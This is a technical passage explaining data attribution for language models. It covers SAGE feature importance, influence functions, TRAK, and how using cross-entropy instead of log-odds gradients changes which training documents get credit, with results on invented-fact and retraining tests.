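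Covert and colleagues prove that no feature can have a negative SAGE value if the model is optimal and the loss is cross-entropy or squared error, so a negative value is a useful warning. They also used SAGE to find corrupted data. In a dataset about a bank's marketing calls, they shifted the month by one in one test set and changed the unit of call duration in two others. Accuracy fell each time, and the SAGE values showed which feature they had altered.

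The evidence that SAGE ranks features better than simpler methods is weaker. Covert and colleagues retrained models on thousands of feature subsets and compared each model's performance with the total importance of its features. SAGE had the best or nearly the best correlation on all five datasets, but its correlation was never more than about 0.003 higher than that of permutation tests, which shuffle one feature at a time. Removing one feature and retraining worked badly on the two datasets with the most features, because the remaining features compensated for the missing one.

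SAGE can also give credit to a feature that the model ignores. If the model uses only one of two identical features, knowing either is equally informative, so each gets half the credit. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) counts this as a failure, while Covert and colleagues think it may sometimes be desirable. In practice, their algorithm fills in missing features independently of the known ones, which reduces the problem but gives the model unrealistic combinations. Sarpong and Commey also warn against using SAGE values to select features. Both identical features would get positive credit, although one is redundant.

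### Crediting training documents

The eligible features can also be the documents a model was trained on. Training-data attribution estimates how a chosen quantity would differ if one of these documents had been missing. Retraining the model without each document would measure this directly but takes far too much computation, so most methods use gradients instead.

Let θ be the model's parameters, L(d) the training loss on document d, and f(q) the quantity of interest for a query q. One training step on d changes the parameters by −η∇L(d), where η is the step size. To first order, f(q) then changes by

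−η ∇f(q) · ∇L(d)

All derivatives here are with respect to the parameters, not the input. If the two gradients point in opposite directions, training on the document raises f. Influence functions refine this estimate:

I(d, q) = −∇f(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. It accounts for the other documents, whose losses limit changes to the parameters they depend on. A language model's H is too large to compute exactly, so methods differ mainly in how they approximate it.

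The formula does not specify f. For the query "Marie Curie was born in", f could be the log-probability of "Warsaw", its logit, or its logit minus that of "Paris". A document that trains the model to predict a city might raise both logits, and would then have influence on the first two quantities but little on the third. The log-probability and the log-odds of a single answer token rank the documents identically, as they do input features when plain gradients are used. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) notes that some choices of f work better in practice, and uses the log-odds for most classifiers and the training loss for GPT-2.

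The likelihood of one answer may be too specific for explaining a general behavior. In an example from *Concept Influence*, a fine-tuned model answers a question about revenge with violent advice, and the answer also mentions identity checks and privacy. Explaining the loss on this answer turns up training data about legal terms and tax relief. *Concept Influence* then replaces the loss with the activation of a direction for "evil" inside the model, much like the toxicity probe, and the top results are about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

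They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets in which half of the examples were harmful or wrong, removed the examples with the highest scores, and retrained. Another language model rated the retrained model as less evil when they scored examples by influence on the "evil" direction than when they scored them by influence on the loss. This test favors the direction, since the ratings measure the same trait. A much faster method just measures how strongly each document activates the direction. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples instead of 1,170, and gave the best results on a real dataset of conversations. But it sometimes failed completely when the training data looked unlike the behavior being traced, as with faulty solutions to math problems.

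### Why cross-entropy shrinks confident tokens

The formula contains a second loss, L(d), which measures error on the training document. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (October 2026) changes this one. For a token with probability p, it replaces the cross-entropy, L_CE = −log p, with the negative log-odds, L_LO = −log(p / (1 − p)). The two gradients are related in the same way as for an image classifier. Since ∇L_CE = −∇p / p and ∇L_LO = −∇p / (p(1 − p)),

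∇L_CE = (1 − p) ∇L_LO

At p = 0.5, the cross-entropy gradient is half as long as the log-odds gradient, and at p = 0.99 it is one hundredth as long. The log-odds gradient with respect to the logits doesn't shrink toward zero as p approaches 1, because its length always lies between 1 and √2.

For one token, the factor 1 − p is a scalar, so both gradients point in the same direction. But a document's gradient is a sum over its tokens, and each token has its own factor. Suppose one token has the log-odds gradient (1, 0) and p = 0.99, and another has (0, 1) and p = 0.5. The log-odds gradients add up to (1, 1), while the cross-entropy gradients add up to (0.01, 0.5), which points almost entirely in the second token's direction.

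This can reverse the ranking of two documents. Suppose document A states the fact in question. Under the log-odds, the token that states it has p = 0.99 and contributes 5 to the document's score, and 40 other tokens with p = 0.5 contribute 0.02 each. Document B is irrelevant, and its 40 tokens with p = 0.5 contribute 0.04 each. A scores 5.8 and B scores 1.6 under the log-odds, but A scores 0.45 and B scores 0.8 under cross-entropy.

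### Tracing invented facts

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* tests this by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so that the documents that taught each fact are known. One task teaches made-up functions that always return the same value. In a harder version, the training data also includes one-line distractors that copy the wording of the queries but describe other functions. Another task teaches rules such as sending suitcases with a red strap to the "Birch" queue and all others to "Cedar".

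The models learned 50 facts from up to 50 documents each. Recall is the share of a fact's N documents that a method ranks among its top N. In the table, Grad-Dot is the plain product of gradients, and EK-FAC is an influence function that uses an approximation of H. "Top 10" means that a document's score is averaged over its ten highest-scoring tokens instead of all its tokens.

| Task and method | Cross-entropy, all tokens | Cross-entropy, top 10 | Log-odds, all tokens | Log-odds, top 10 |
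|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions, Grad-Dot | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Functions, EK-FAC | 0.59 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| With distractors, Grad-Dot | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| With distractors, EK-FAC | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| Rules, Grad-Dot | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Rules, EK-FAC | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

The paper reports gains of 35 to 72 percentage points for six methods, but these gains combine the effects of both changes. On the plain function task, the log-odds alone are enough. With distractors, they seem to fail without the top-10 rule, mainly because averaging over all tokens favors the distractors, which are only about 12 tokens long. Summing the log-odds scores instead of averaging them gives recall of 0.85 for Grad-Dot and 0.99 for EK-FAC.

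The distractor test may penalize cross-entropy a little unfairly. Each distractor ends in the same answer token as the function it imitates, so it could have influenced the model's answer. Models trained without distractors learned the functions at least as well, so the distractors weren't necessary, but they may still have affected the models trained on them.

BM25, a standard keyword search that doesn't use the model, had a recall of at least 0.96 on all three tasks. It is a better choice than most of these methods if the goal is only to find documents that state a fact. Finding the documents that changed the model is a different problem, and testing whether a method can do it requires retraining the model.

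### TRAK and the retraining test

The log-odds were already a target in training-data attribution in 2023, when Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, chose them for mathematical convenience. If f is the log-odds of the correct class, the cross-entropy is

−log p = log(1 + exp(−f))

This is the loss of logistic regression, for which statisticians have a good formula for the effect of removing one example. TRAK treats f as approximately linear in the parameters and applies this formula to the network. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) uses the same identity to extend its theory of TRAK to many classes.

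TRAK's target for the query is the log-odds f, but its formula weights each training example as the cross-entropy loss does. The derivative of that loss, log(1 + exp(−f)), with respect to f is −(1 − p), so the formula multiplies each training example's score by 1 − p.

Park and colleagues tested TRAK on mT5-small, a language model with 300 million parameters, fine-tuned on sentences stating facts. Removing the examples that TRAK ranked highest and retraining lowered accuracy on the selected facts by 34%. Removing the sentences annotated as stating those facts lowered it by only 12%, and removing the examples BM25 ranked highest lowered it by 10%. This may be because a model can learn an answer from a pattern in other sentences. For example, "A person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian" may help it work out what to call a person from Korea.

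The 2026 study repeated this test with 50 facts, removing 11,522 of about 1.56 million training examples. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell compared with models retrained on all the data. Switching TRAK to the log-odds means dropping the factor 1 − p.

| Method | Cross-entropy weighting | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 8 | 40 |
| EK-FAC | 30 | 44 |
| Grad-Dot | 7 | 22 |

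Removing all the annotated sentences caused a drop of 9 points, and removing what BM25 selected caused a drop of 15. TRAK's 8 points aren't directly comparable with the 34% from 2023, partly because the newer study used one model instead of averaging over several.

This is stronger evidence for the log-odds than the recall figures are, because accuracy after retraining doesn't depend on either loss. But removing the examples identified using the log-odds also lowered accuracy on other facts of the same type, such as other people's birthplaces, by 8 to 15 points, compared with 3 to 11 under the cross-entropy weighting. Some of the removed examples probably taught the model how to answer a type of question rather than one particular fact.

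### Should well-predicted tokens count less?

The factor 1 − p is defensible because the influence formula requires the gradient of the model's training loss, which was cross-entropy. If the log-odds replace cross-entropy, the score no longer estimates the effect of giving the document slightly more or less weight in training. Someone choosing data for further training may want that estimate, because the model has little left to learn from a document it already predicts well.

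Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, found some support for this. When they traced facts in a model with eight billion parameters, cross-entropy gradients did slightly better than gradients of the log-odds or the logit. One of their main tests takes a single extra training step on a retrieved document and measures how much the probability of the answer rises, which is close to what the cross-entropy gradient predicts.

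The log-odds also give full weight to tokens that are easy for uninteresting reasons, such as "York" after "New". This was a problem in the 2026 study's mT5 test because every target contained formatting tokens that the model predicted almost perfectly. The study left those tokens out of the loss.

The defense is much weaker when the question is where the model learned something. A token may have p = 0.99 because the model trained on that very document, and the factor then hides the document's effect. The influence formula describes a small change around the finished model, while the retraining test removes documents from the start. This difference is probably why the log-odds did better in that test despite being the wrong loss in theory. Methods that add up gradients from eight checkpoints saved during training should have less of this problem, yet with cross-entropy they also had low recall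 on the invented facts. The training loss fell quickly, so even the first checkpoint may have been saved too late.

How much the choice matters also depends on how much of its data the model has memorized. In the model that Chang and colleagues studied, the average of 1 − p over a document's tokens ranged from 0.6 to 1.0, and multiplying scores by this average made little difference. In the 2026 function task with distractors, the average was below 0.01 for the documents that taught the functions and almost 0.2 for the distractors, so this weighting favored the distractors by a factor of about 20 or more. Those models were an extreme case. Fine-tuning had lowered one model's score on a test of general knowledge by 30 percentage points.

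Neither loss can distinguish a token the model could already predict from one it learned from the document. For fine-tuning, one could also compute each token's probability in the original model and give full weight only to tokens whose probability rose during training. "York" would then get little weight, while a newly learned fact would keep its full weight.
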